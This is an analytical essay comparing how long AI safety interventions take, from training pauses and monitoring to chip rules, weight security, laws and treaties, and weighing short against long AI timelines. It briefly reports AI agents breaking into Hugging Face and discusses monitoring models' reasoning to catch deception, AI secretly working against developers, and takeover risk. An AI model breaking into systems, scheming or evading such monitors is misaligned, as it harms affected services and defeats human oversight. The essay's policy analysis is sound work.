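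Those 35 seconds may be a small part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted in August, under which it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. So an hour could pass before anyone ordered a pause. The model that monitors training can now order the pause itself, which could save most of that hour but may also interrupt harmless work.

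OpenAI has also paused whole parts of its research. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October, and then resumed it without live internet access.

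A pause takes effect immediately but is temporary. A two-week pause makes another intervention feasible only if that intervention would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than two weeks. Even then, the pause works only if no other company reaches the dangerous capability first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require one.

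OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers around its models and extend its monitoring, which in August used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. By November it was monitoring most uses of its frontier models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Expanding monitoring to this scale therefore took about four months from the July incident, though the company already had a smaller system to build on.

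Safety policies, in which a company describes which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do about them, take somewhat longer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, nine months later in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' policies and measures to protect model weights in eleven.

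Writing a policy takes less time than finding good evidence that a model meets it. OpenAI now wants a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives the first guidelines, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Policies also go out of date. In August, OpenAI was rewriting a policy that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

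Governments can act within months if an agency already has the legal power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments. Drafting such a rule still takes months, and a new government can repeal it just as quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader rule on chip exports, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

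### One to five years

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) described five levels of protection. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

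When RAND, an American research institute, announced the report in May 2024, it picked out seven urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and letting fewer people use them. None was in wide use, but RAND considered all seven feasible within a year. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND estimated that a company could introduce all 262 controls that make up level 3 in six to twelve months.

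Two and a half years after the first report, the leading companies had still not clearly reached level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3. RAND's estimate may still be right if the companies never fully decided to go ahead.

AI companies have reasons to hesitate before tightening security. In the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), former White House official Brianna Rosen explains that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Both could slow research. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and may fall behind its rivals if it spends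 heavily on security. A company that prioritizes security might reach level 3 in a year, but three years is a safer guess for one that doesn't.

RAND judged that Level 5 was impossible in 2024 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Sella Nevo, who led that work, later proposed a two-to-three-year US government programme to develop tamper-resistant hardware, better ways to check software and vet staff, and small secure data centres for testing. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Companies would not have to use any of this straight away, but Nevo wanted the tools to exist in case they became necessary. Nevo also thought the small centres could protect a model that was found to be dangerous only after training.

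Part of this may now be quicker. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers could already build level 5 centres from proven technology. These centres would only run finished models, with few outside connections and software that rarely changes. Developers also need access to the weights while they train and improve a model, which is much harder to combine with this isolation.

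The 32 experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what level 5 requires. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, no amount of time or work would achieve level 5.

Legislation can take one year or more than five. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the process took almost two years if counted from that bill's introduction.

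The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal hardly considered general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so lawmakers had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. Companies also had to adapt, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice.

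Rival countries that agreed to limit AI development would need a way to check each other's compliance. A prototype can already prove which model gave a particular reply, but inspectors would also need to tell whether a foreign data centre was secretly training a more powerful model, without seeing the centre's commercial or military secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), want the US government to speed up work on verification technology now. They are unsure whether anyone should slow AI research, but warn that their preferred way of doing so will be impossible without early preparation.

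Verification technology might take three years, but this is a guess. Engineers would have to design the devices and build enough of them, and each government would want time to test them against attacks before relying on them. If verification required new features in AI chips, covering most of the world's computing would take longer, because companies use chips for several years before replacing them.

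### More than five years

Past arms control treaties are the best guide to how long an AI treaty with working inspections might take. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over medium-range nuclear missiles in November 1981, and the first inspections under their treaty began in July 1988, more than six and a half years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about seventeen years from the first working group in 1980 until it came into force in 1997.

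The New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took only two years, from the first talks in May 2009 to the first inspections in April 2011. The United States and Russia had already inspected each other's weapons for nearly fifteen years under an earlier treaty, so they could adapt existing procedures. A first AI treaty would have no earlier treaty to build on, although a frightening incident might persuade governments to move faster. Developing the verification technology might also add to the time needed, unless negotiators worked on the political terms in the meantime.

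New research fields take a long time to grow because experienced researchers have to train the next ones. A doctorate takes around five years, so a field with few supervisors can grow only slowly at first. Forethought reports that effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety researchers came from, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, a field would be 1.2 to 1.6 times as large after two years, 1.6 to 3.1 times as large after five, and 4 to 28 times as large after fifteen. Growing tenfold would take about ten years at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one.

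The field of AI safety may grow faster than this while it has money and public attention, and a small field can sometimes do important work. But doubling the number of people in a field does not double the number who have ten years' experience.

Political careers depend on the electoral calendar. Most American states will next elect legislators in November 2028. A candidate who won then and moved to Congress at the next opportunity would arrive in January 2031, just over four years from now, and would have little influence as a newcomer. Reaching a position from which they could shape AI policy would more realistically take ten years. Advising politicians who already hold such positions is much quicker.

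Forethought also expects a strong AI safety community in China to take a long time to build. Such a community would be more valuable on a longer horizon, because Chinese companies would then be more likely to be in the lead. Chinese researchers would need jobs, funding and some support from officials, and people abroad can do little to speed that up. Ten years is again a guess at the time needed.

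### What fits into two, five and fifteen years

The table gives a central estimate and an uncertainty range for each intervention. Most of the figures are rough, and those for verification and foreign safety communities are the least certain.

| Intervention | Lead time in years (range) | Slowest step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system for halting a company's models | 0.2 (0.1–0.5) | Connecting every job to it | OpenAI, NDTV |
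| Monitoring of most uses of a company's models | 0.3 (0.2–1) | Extending it to every kind of work | OpenAI |
| Emergency rule on chips | 0.5 (0.2–1) | Drafting and political approval | Guess from recent US rules |
| Company safety policy | 0.75 (0.5–1) | Agreeing on thresholds | The promise made in Seoul |
| Level 3 security | 1 (0.5–3) | Accepting slower research | RAND, Daily Sabah |
| State law requiring openness | 1 (1–2) | Getting the governor's signature | California's law |
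| Level 5 security | 3 (2–6) | Developing and building secure facilities | Nevo |
| Verification technology | 3 (2–6) | Testing that satisfies both sides | Guess |
| Major AI law | 4.3 (3–5.3) | Negotiation between institutions | The EU's AI Act |
| Treaty with working inspections | 10 (2–17) | Negotiation and ratification | Arms control treaties |
| New research field | 10 (5–24) | Training experienced researchers | Growth rates from Forethought |
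| Political careers | 10 (4–20) | Winning several elections | US electoral calendar |
| Safety community in another country | 10 (5–20) | Gaining local support | Guess |

By the central estimates, six of the thirteen interventions fit within two years, nine within five years and all thirteen within fifteen. The second table shows the counts if every intervention takes the shortest or the longest time in its range.

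| Horizon | Every lead time at its shortest | Central estimates | Every lead time at its longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 years | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| 15 years | 13 | 13 | 9 |

The five-year count is the least certain, because seven of the thirteen ranges either start below five years and end above it or end at exactly five. If each intervention is equally likely to take its shortest, central or longest time, the expected number of interventions that fit is about 6.7 in two years, 9.3 in five and 11.7 in fifteen.

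The extreme counts become more likely if the same cause affects several interventions. A government that pays little attention to AI would probably delay legislation, level 5 security, verification and a treaty, while one that suddenly became alarmed might speed up all four.

The count also depends on how the options are grouped. A single company can carry out four of the six interventions that fit into two years, namely halts, monitoring, a safety policy and level 3 security. If these four counted as one intervention, the totals would be 3, 6 and 10 instead of 6, 9 and 13. The share of the fifteen-year list that fits into two years would then be 30% instead of 46%.

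None of the six interventions commits a rival country to anything. An export rule can make it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power, but it cannot guarantee that both countries will hold back. On the central estimates, the technology to verify an agreement with another country would be ready within five years, but the treaty itself would be achievable only on the longest horizon.

Even with fifteen years left, the four slowest interventions have to start within the next five years. With five years left, work on a law like the EU's has to start within about eight months, and work on level 5 security within two years.

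### A plan for the shortest horizon

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to work out what could be done if an AI system could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He assumed the company believed this and would follow his plan, but would not accept a delay of more than three months. He also assumed no major treaties, no large new laws in the United States or Britain, and no breakthroughs in safety research.

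He set two minimum goals. Companies should have at least level 4 security by the time they have such a system, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be secretly working against its developers, or they must at least be able to stop it from succeeding. If the developers could trust that AI, it could do much of the remaining safety research.

Hobbhahn divided the work into two layers. The first, essential layer included monitoring what models do and how they reason, testing them, learning when they deceive people, and tightening security. The second included better training methods, more openness about companies' plans, and research into how models work internally. He compared the result to fitting a car with brakes, without yet considering seatbelts or airbags.

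He thought it was probably impossible to carry out everything in level 5 within two or three years, so he recommended choosing the most important parts. With so little time, he also thought it too risky to wait for fundamental research to explain how models work. He would have liked companies to be as careful about safety as the military, but did not expect them to become that careful in time. He therefore suggested plans that assume they won't be, for example by tightly restricting what most employees can do.

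One commenter pointed out that the plan left governments out almost entirely. Governments and their advisers can do some things quickly, such as showing officials what dangerous models can do, preparing for emergencies and drafting proposals in case politicians become more worried. Someone who expects no major laws within two years can easily overlook these steps too.

Hobbhahn's timeline looks less extreme now than it did nearly two years ago. He expected AI systems in 2026 to reliably handle a full day's machine learning engineering and sometimes produce high-quality original research. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and as regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics.

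Companies have made uneven progress on his list. OpenAI's monitoring now covers much of what he asked for, but the company expanded it greatly only after its models caused a serious incident. Its two pauses were well within his three-month limit. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases partly meet his request for detailed published plans. Security is furthest behind, since he wanted level 4 by about 2027 and the leading companies are still at or below level 3. He was slightly too pessimistic about legislation, because California passed its law within nine months of his post, though it requires openness more than safety.

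His first recommendation was to keep models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what they are doing, even if that doubled the cost of ordinary use. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Companies can set up this monitoring within months, but they can use it only while models still reason in writing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the opportunity to do this is shrinking, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

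## Whether fewer options mean less influence

By the central estimates above, someone trying to reduce AI risk has thirteen interventions to choose from if fifteen years remain, but only six if two years remain. That person may still do more good on the shorter horizon, because their effect also depends on how many others are doing the same work, how large the risk is and how much access the person has to the companies building AI. Researchers disagree about which horizon offers the most leverage.

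### Why one person might matter more

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and their number grows by 20% a year. Together they do 2,200 person-years of work in two years and about 26,000 in ten. Suppose also that the risk falls by the same amount each time the total work doubles. One extra person-year then reduces the risk about twelve times as much if the deadline is in two years as if it is in ten.

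The difference is smaller over a career, because someone who works until the deadline puts in ten years on the long horizon and only two on the short one. Over the whole period, they contribute about 2.4 times as much on the short horizon as on the long one. That advantage disappears if they average 2.4 times their current productivity over the long horizon while their colleagues do not improve. A student might manage this, but a senior researcher probably wouldn't.

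The field still achieves more in ten years, because 26,000 person-years is about three and a half doublings of 2,200. Having less time can therefore reduce what the field achieves in total while increasing what each person adds.

People in AI safety also now have unusually close ties to the leading developers, and many work for them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate, one of them Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR.

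Forethought expects this kind of access to become rarer, because governments may take over AI projects, more people will compete for developers' attention, and the leading companies may be Chinese. OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, so their visit is weaker evidence that outsiders could change a decision the company had already made.

Greenblatt thinks people should give extra weight to short horizons. Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving summarises Greenblatt's reasons in *Timelines to what? A proposal*, a June 2026 post on Multiplier. One is that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem before it arrives. Another, which follows from Ord's point about nearsightedness, is that people can already guess which companies and countries would build AI that comes soon, which techniques they would use and who would be in office.

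### When a higher risk is easier to reduce

A larger risk can be reduced by a larger amount. If the chance of an AI takeover is 40% on a short horizon and 10% on a long one, interventions could lower it by up to 40 percentage points in the first case but only 10 in the second. But a very large risk may also be hard to reduce.

One way to model this is with an S-shaped curve, on which a little extra effort raises the chance of success, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). Effort therefore helps most when success and failure are equally likely. An optimist might put the risk of failure at 20% if AI comes soon and 5% if it comes late. The same effort would then raise the chance of success 3.4 times as much on the short horizon. For a pessimist who puts the two risks at 95% and 60%, it would raise the chance of success five times as much on the long horizon.

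Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists both arguments among the reasons for and against focusing on short horizons. The first argument also depends on how the total risk divides between early and late AI. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of disaster, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 10% risk. Each case then contributes eight percentage points to the total risk, so the 20% chance of early arrival accounts for half of it.

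The risk may not be higher if AI comes soon. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values. Models built by some later method, such as learning to win strategy games from scratch, might not have that grasp. Forethought still expects the risk to be lower if AI comes later, because more people will have worked on it and AI will probably improve more slowly at the critical time.

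### What a longer horizon adds

A longer horizon gives people more time to find out what would help. Researchers have studied some important dangers in depth only in the last few years, including the use of AI to stage a coup. With another decade, they might find better interventions than any now on the list.

It also gives donors time to spend their money. Anthropic went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at that price. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of the company's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If the deadline is the end of 2027, they will have less than a year to choose projects and pay for them.

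Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but the amounts are very large compared with what charities receive now. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His organisation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

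Suppose AI safety organisations can make good use of $1 billion this year and 50% more each year after that. If their only donor had $20 billion, that donor could usefully spend just 5% of it in the first year, and would need about six years to spend it all. On a short horizon, a shortage of experienced people would limit the work more than a shortage of money.

The money may not last, though. TNW points out that the budget for examining AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Over a long horizon, AI could slump or new companies could overtake today's leaders, and either would shrink the fortunes donors plan to give away. Donors could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

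### Counting the value of the future

In Forethought's January 2026 analysis, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor thought that earlier comparisons had overlooked the fact that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They measured the value of the future on a scale from 0, for a future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best future people could achieve.

If p is the chance of avoiding a takeover and V is the value of the future if people do avoid it, the expected value is p × V. An intervention that raises p from p₀ to p₁ and V from V₀ to V₁ therefore adds

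(p₁ − p₀) × V₀ + p₁ × (V₁ − V₀).

The first part is the reduction in risk times the value of the future without a takeover (V). The second is the improvement in that future times the chance of reaching it (p). Suppose p rises from 60% to 65% and V rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Reducing the risk adds 0.010 and improving the future adds 0.013.

MacAskill and Taylor described a scenario for each of their three dates for fully automated AI research:

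- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, and AI then improves very quickly. Governments have barely begun to use AI, and no binding international agreements are in place.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. People have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better.
- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress at the critical time is probably slower, which leaves longer to use human-level AI researchers.

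The estimate of V assumes that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. People would probably miss those futures if fewer than twenty individuals controlled almost all resources, or if a pandemic or great-power war did lasting damage. The same is true if nobody with good enough values had any power, or if people fixed their values too early or failed to bargain with groups who wanted different things. Each probability in the table is conditional on people having avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above.

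| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving some power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
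| Value of the future, V | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Multiplying the four chances in each column gives V. (Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14.) Taylor's V is three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because he thinks fewer people's values would be good enough. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on the ratios.

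By Taylor's estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 (0.27/0.21). By MacAskill's, it is worth about 1.54 times as much (0.068/0.044). Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to reduce it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there by Taylor's estimates, or by more than 1.54 points by MacAskill's.

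### Different advice for different people

MacAskill and Taylor thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start straight away might well pass that test. Because few others could do this work in time, these people might reduce the risk by much more than an extra half. They would therefore have more leverage under the short horizon, even though the future would be worth less.

The end of 2027 is about thirteen months away. By the central estimates in the previous section, the six quickest interventions could all still be completed in that time. But a company that wanted level 3 security by then, or a state that wanted a new law, would have to start by the end of December 2026.

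Funders are less likely to pass the test, because a large donation is hard to spend well in a year. MacAskill and Taylor suggested that funders plan for dates closer to 2035, when there will be more organisations to fund, and perhaps AI researchers too.

People trying to improve the future that follows if no takeover happens should plan for a later date, such as 2045, because their work is wasted if a takeover happens, and one is less likely later. MacAskill and Taylor give no figures, but suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% in 2027 and 85% in 2045. A project that would raise the value of a future without a takeover by 0.01 then adds an expected 0.006 in 2027 and 0.0085 in 2045.

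This advice depends on how much the project could improve the future, and the table gives values without the project, so its low values for 2045 do not count against the advice. MacAskill and Taylor were unsure whether people could improve the future more on a long horizon or a short one. People would understand the problems better by 2045 but would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. With the figures above, 2027 would be the better choice if the same work could improve the future at least 42% more in 2027 than in 2045.

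### How easily the estimates could change

The two authors called several of their numbers guesses and warned that a slightly different model, or another attempt on a different day, could make 2027 come out best. Before calculating, they had expected the future to be worth most on long horizons. They considered their results less important than the general point that the value of the future matters as well as the risk.

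Taylor's preference for 2035 over 2027 depends almost entirely on the two rows about values and reflection, which she said were guesses she could not fully explain. If her 2027 figures in those rows matched her 2035 ones, the future would be worth 0.26 in 2027, and the gap would shrink from 29% to about 4%. The case for funders to plan for 2035 would then have to depend on how hard it is to spend money quickly.

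The estimates for 2045 depend heavily on China. Taylor put China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every other country, at 10%, 30% and 50% in the three scenarios, and the United States' chance at 85%, 55% and 35%. She thought power would become extremely concentrated in about half the cases where China won. Where the United States won, she put the chance of this at 22%, 10% and 7%. It falls across the scenarios because she expected coups to be less likely with slower AI progress and more time for the world to prepare.

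Suppose instead that China's chance stayed at 10% and the United States gained the difference. Taylor's estimate for 2035 would rise from 0.27 to 0.30, and the product of her four figures for 2045 would rise from 0.16 to 0.19. Her lower figures for values and reflection in 2045 come partly from the same worry about China. If they also stayed at their 2035 levels, the product for 2045 would be 0.30 too, and the long horizon would no longer look worse.

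One commenter complained that the analysis hardly explained an important premise, that the United States would lose its lead. MacAskill and Taylor's main reasons were that China might learn to make advanced chips itself and could probably expand its industry faster. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which expects an American victory if AI advances soon, gives them some support. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin rapidly improving itself until the 2030s, but suggests that strict sanctions, extended to key equipment and components, could keep China dependent on foreign chips until the late 2030s. China's chances in 2035 therefore depend partly on what the United States does before then.

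How much worse a Chinese lead would be is also uncertain. MacAskill, crediting Taylor, noted that advanced AI might spread false but compelling ideologies, and that a state that controlled information might resist them better than an open society. He still thought good ideas were more likely to win in an open society, but he was least sure about this part of the estimate.

### Weighing periods instead of dates

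Levin doubts that people should treat the arrival of transformative AI as a single deadline, since they will make important decisions both before and after it. He asked Greenblatt how the importance of those decisions was spread over time, then multiplied each share by a rough figure for leverage. The last column shows the results scaled to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after counting leverage |
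|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The years after 2036 matter most if leverage is ignored, but least once it is counted. Levin adapted the leverage figures from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and says the figures may be completely wrong.

He applies the figures to someone considering a two-year master's degree from January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Without it, they can work in all three periods up to 2036, which together contain 60% of the important decisions. If they take the degree, they miss the first period but are 40% more effective in the next two, which contain 45% of the decisions. That is worth 1.4 × 45, or 63, so the degree is slightly better.

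If work before 2029 has three times the leverage, the first period counts for 45 instead of 15, and skipping the degree wins by 90 to 63. The two choices come out level if leverage before 2029 is 1.2 times as high as in the following years. Levin could therefore be badly wrong about the size of the advantage and still be right about the degree, provided early leverage is above that level.

A degree at least remains useful if AI arrives later. Levin is more doubtful about research aimed specifically at long horizons, because both of Greenblatt's reasons count against it.

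Delaney also gives slightly more weight to the reasons for acting on short horizons. If people prepare for early AI and it comes late, they have time to change their plans, but they cannot make up lost time if they make the opposite mistake. This argument doesn't apply to slow work such as building a community. He mentions politics as a possible reason to plan for later, since people who think the Trump administration is unlikely to regulate AI may expect more success under its successor.

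He tentatively suggests that people focus on the date by which they think AI has about a 30% chance of arriving, which is earlier than their median forecast. But he would give different advice to two people with identical forecasts if one worked at a leading AI company and the other was still at school. The employee can help with safeguards this month, so they lose little by planning for a short horizon. The pupil may need ten years to reach a position with any influence, and would do better to prepare for the possibility that AI takes that long.

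## Planning when the deadline is unknown

Someone who plans for AI to arrive in 2030 may find that it arrives in 2028 or in 2045, and those two cases call for different work. This is a problem for Oscar Delaney's advice to choose one date and plan for it. In his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risk people should do first and which they should leave until the danger is closer.

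### Which work to do first

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging what will help against a distant threat, was his reason for leaving work until later. Against this, he set four considerations that favour starting early:

- *Course setting* is working out whether a movement is going in the right direction. A correction in the first year improves the work of every later year.
- *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains early can use them for longer.
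- *Growth* is work that leads to more work later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
- *Serial depth*, the need to finish some stages before starting others, gives some reason to begin research early. But Ord could not tell whether it outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

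He advised spending the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. Money, influence and supporters are safe to build up early because people can use them against whichever danger turns out to matter. He allowed some exceptions, because early research can show whether a risk is real and can attract academics and donors who would not support an idea with no results behind it.

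This advice was written for a longer timeline. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. In a 2026 essay published by Forethought, Ord's own median for transformative AI, a slightly different milestone, was 2038. The date has barely changed from the survey's overall median, but twelve years have passed, so the time left has more than halved.

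A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, which fits Ord's hundredfold return on recruiting. It becomes only nine times as large in twelve years, and 1.7 times in three. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can study systems much closer to the ones that worry them. Both changes favour direct research, and the decade Ord set aside for other work ended in 2024. Yet in 2026 he argued that people working on AI risk were probably neglecting slow projects, because AI may still take much longer than they expect.

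### How wide the forecasts are

Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within about three years and a 10% chance of taking more than a century. Even people who expect advanced AI soon give wide ranges. In a forecast that Ord quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo gives 2028 as the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

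Forecasts also move quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The group defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid progress. These later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so anyone considering a delay has to account for its effect separately.

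Ord argues for a wide range of dates because well-informed people still disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that everyone who disagrees with them is wrong. He also warns against using the uncertainty as an excuse to choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't erupt.

### What a late finish costs

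After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and give people a year or more to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline.

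Slow work is less likely to finish in time under Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential term, and the last column of the table below gives the chance that a project finishing at the end of each term would be in time.

| Presidential term | Chance that AI arrives during it | Chance that a project finishing at its end is in time |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
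| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 37% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 24% |
| Later terms | 24% | |

If a late project is worthless, the expected value of one that finishes in January 2033 is 37% of what it would be worth if it finished in time. To be a better choice than a project that finishes in January 2029, it must be worth about 1.9 times as much (72/37) if both finish in time. A project that finishes in 2037 must be worth three times as much as the 2029 project (72/24), but only about 1.5 times as much as the 2033 project (37/24). The increase from 2033 to 2037 is smaller because Kokotajlo thinks that AI is much more likely to arrive during the next term than during the one after it.

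The slower project needs less of an advantage if late work still does some good. If a late project keeps half its value, the project finishing in 2033 needs to be worth only about 1.3 times as much as the quicker one. But this calculation ignores whatever good the quicker project does during the extra four years.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. The best option is often several times better than the next best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the better choice. He offers no data for this, and someone with Kokotajlo's forecast should expect fewer slow projects to remain the best option.

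### Dividing the effort

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between quick projects, which finish by January 2029, and slow ones, which finish by January 2033. Each kind has diminishing returns, so that spending four times as much achieves only twice as much. If the funder spends x on quick projects and y on slow ones, the expected result is

0.72 × √x + 0.37 × k × √y,

where k is how much more a slow project achieves than a quick one of the same cost, if both are in time. The best division depends on k:

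| Value of slow projects compared with quick ones (k) | Share for slow projects, diminishing returns | Share for slow projects, constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 21% | 0% |
| Twice as much | 51% | 100% |
| Three times as much | 70% | 100% |

When both kinds of project are worth the same, the funder should still spend a fifth of the money on slow ones, even though quick ones are clearly the better bet. Once the best quick projects are funded, the first few million dollars spent on slow projects achieve more than the last few million spent on quick ones. This split achieves 12% more than spending everything on quick projects.

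Uncertainty about the date does not by itself justify a mixture of slow and quick projects. With constant returns, the funder should put everything into whichever kind has the higher expected value, however unsure they are about when AI will arrive. A mixture can also be a mistake when projects have a minimum size. If slow projects are worth the same as quick ones but achieve nothing with less than $70 million, the funder in the example should not fund them.

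A small funder usually faces nearly constant returns and should look at what everyone else is funding. Suppose others have already spent $800 million on quick projects and $100 million on slow ones that are worth the same. The best split of the full $1 billion is about $791 million for quick projects and $209 million for slow ones. Someone with the last $100 million should therefore give all of it to slow projects, even though quick ones deserve most of the total. Similarly, people choosing careers can specialise in one period, as long as too many others don't choose the same one.

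Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for AI arriving soon. He suspects that some people who already work on AI risk go too far the other way, betting on an early date rather than just hedging against it. He admits that this is hard to check, because nobody has a full list of what people in the field are working on. Without that list, it is also harder to follow the advice to work on whatever others have neglected.

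### Four reasons to act before the date is known

A *theory of change* is an account of how work is supposed to lead to a better outcome. People who act before they know the deadline can have four theories of change: starting long projects, shortening the lead times of later projects, keeping options from expiring, and moving the deadline.

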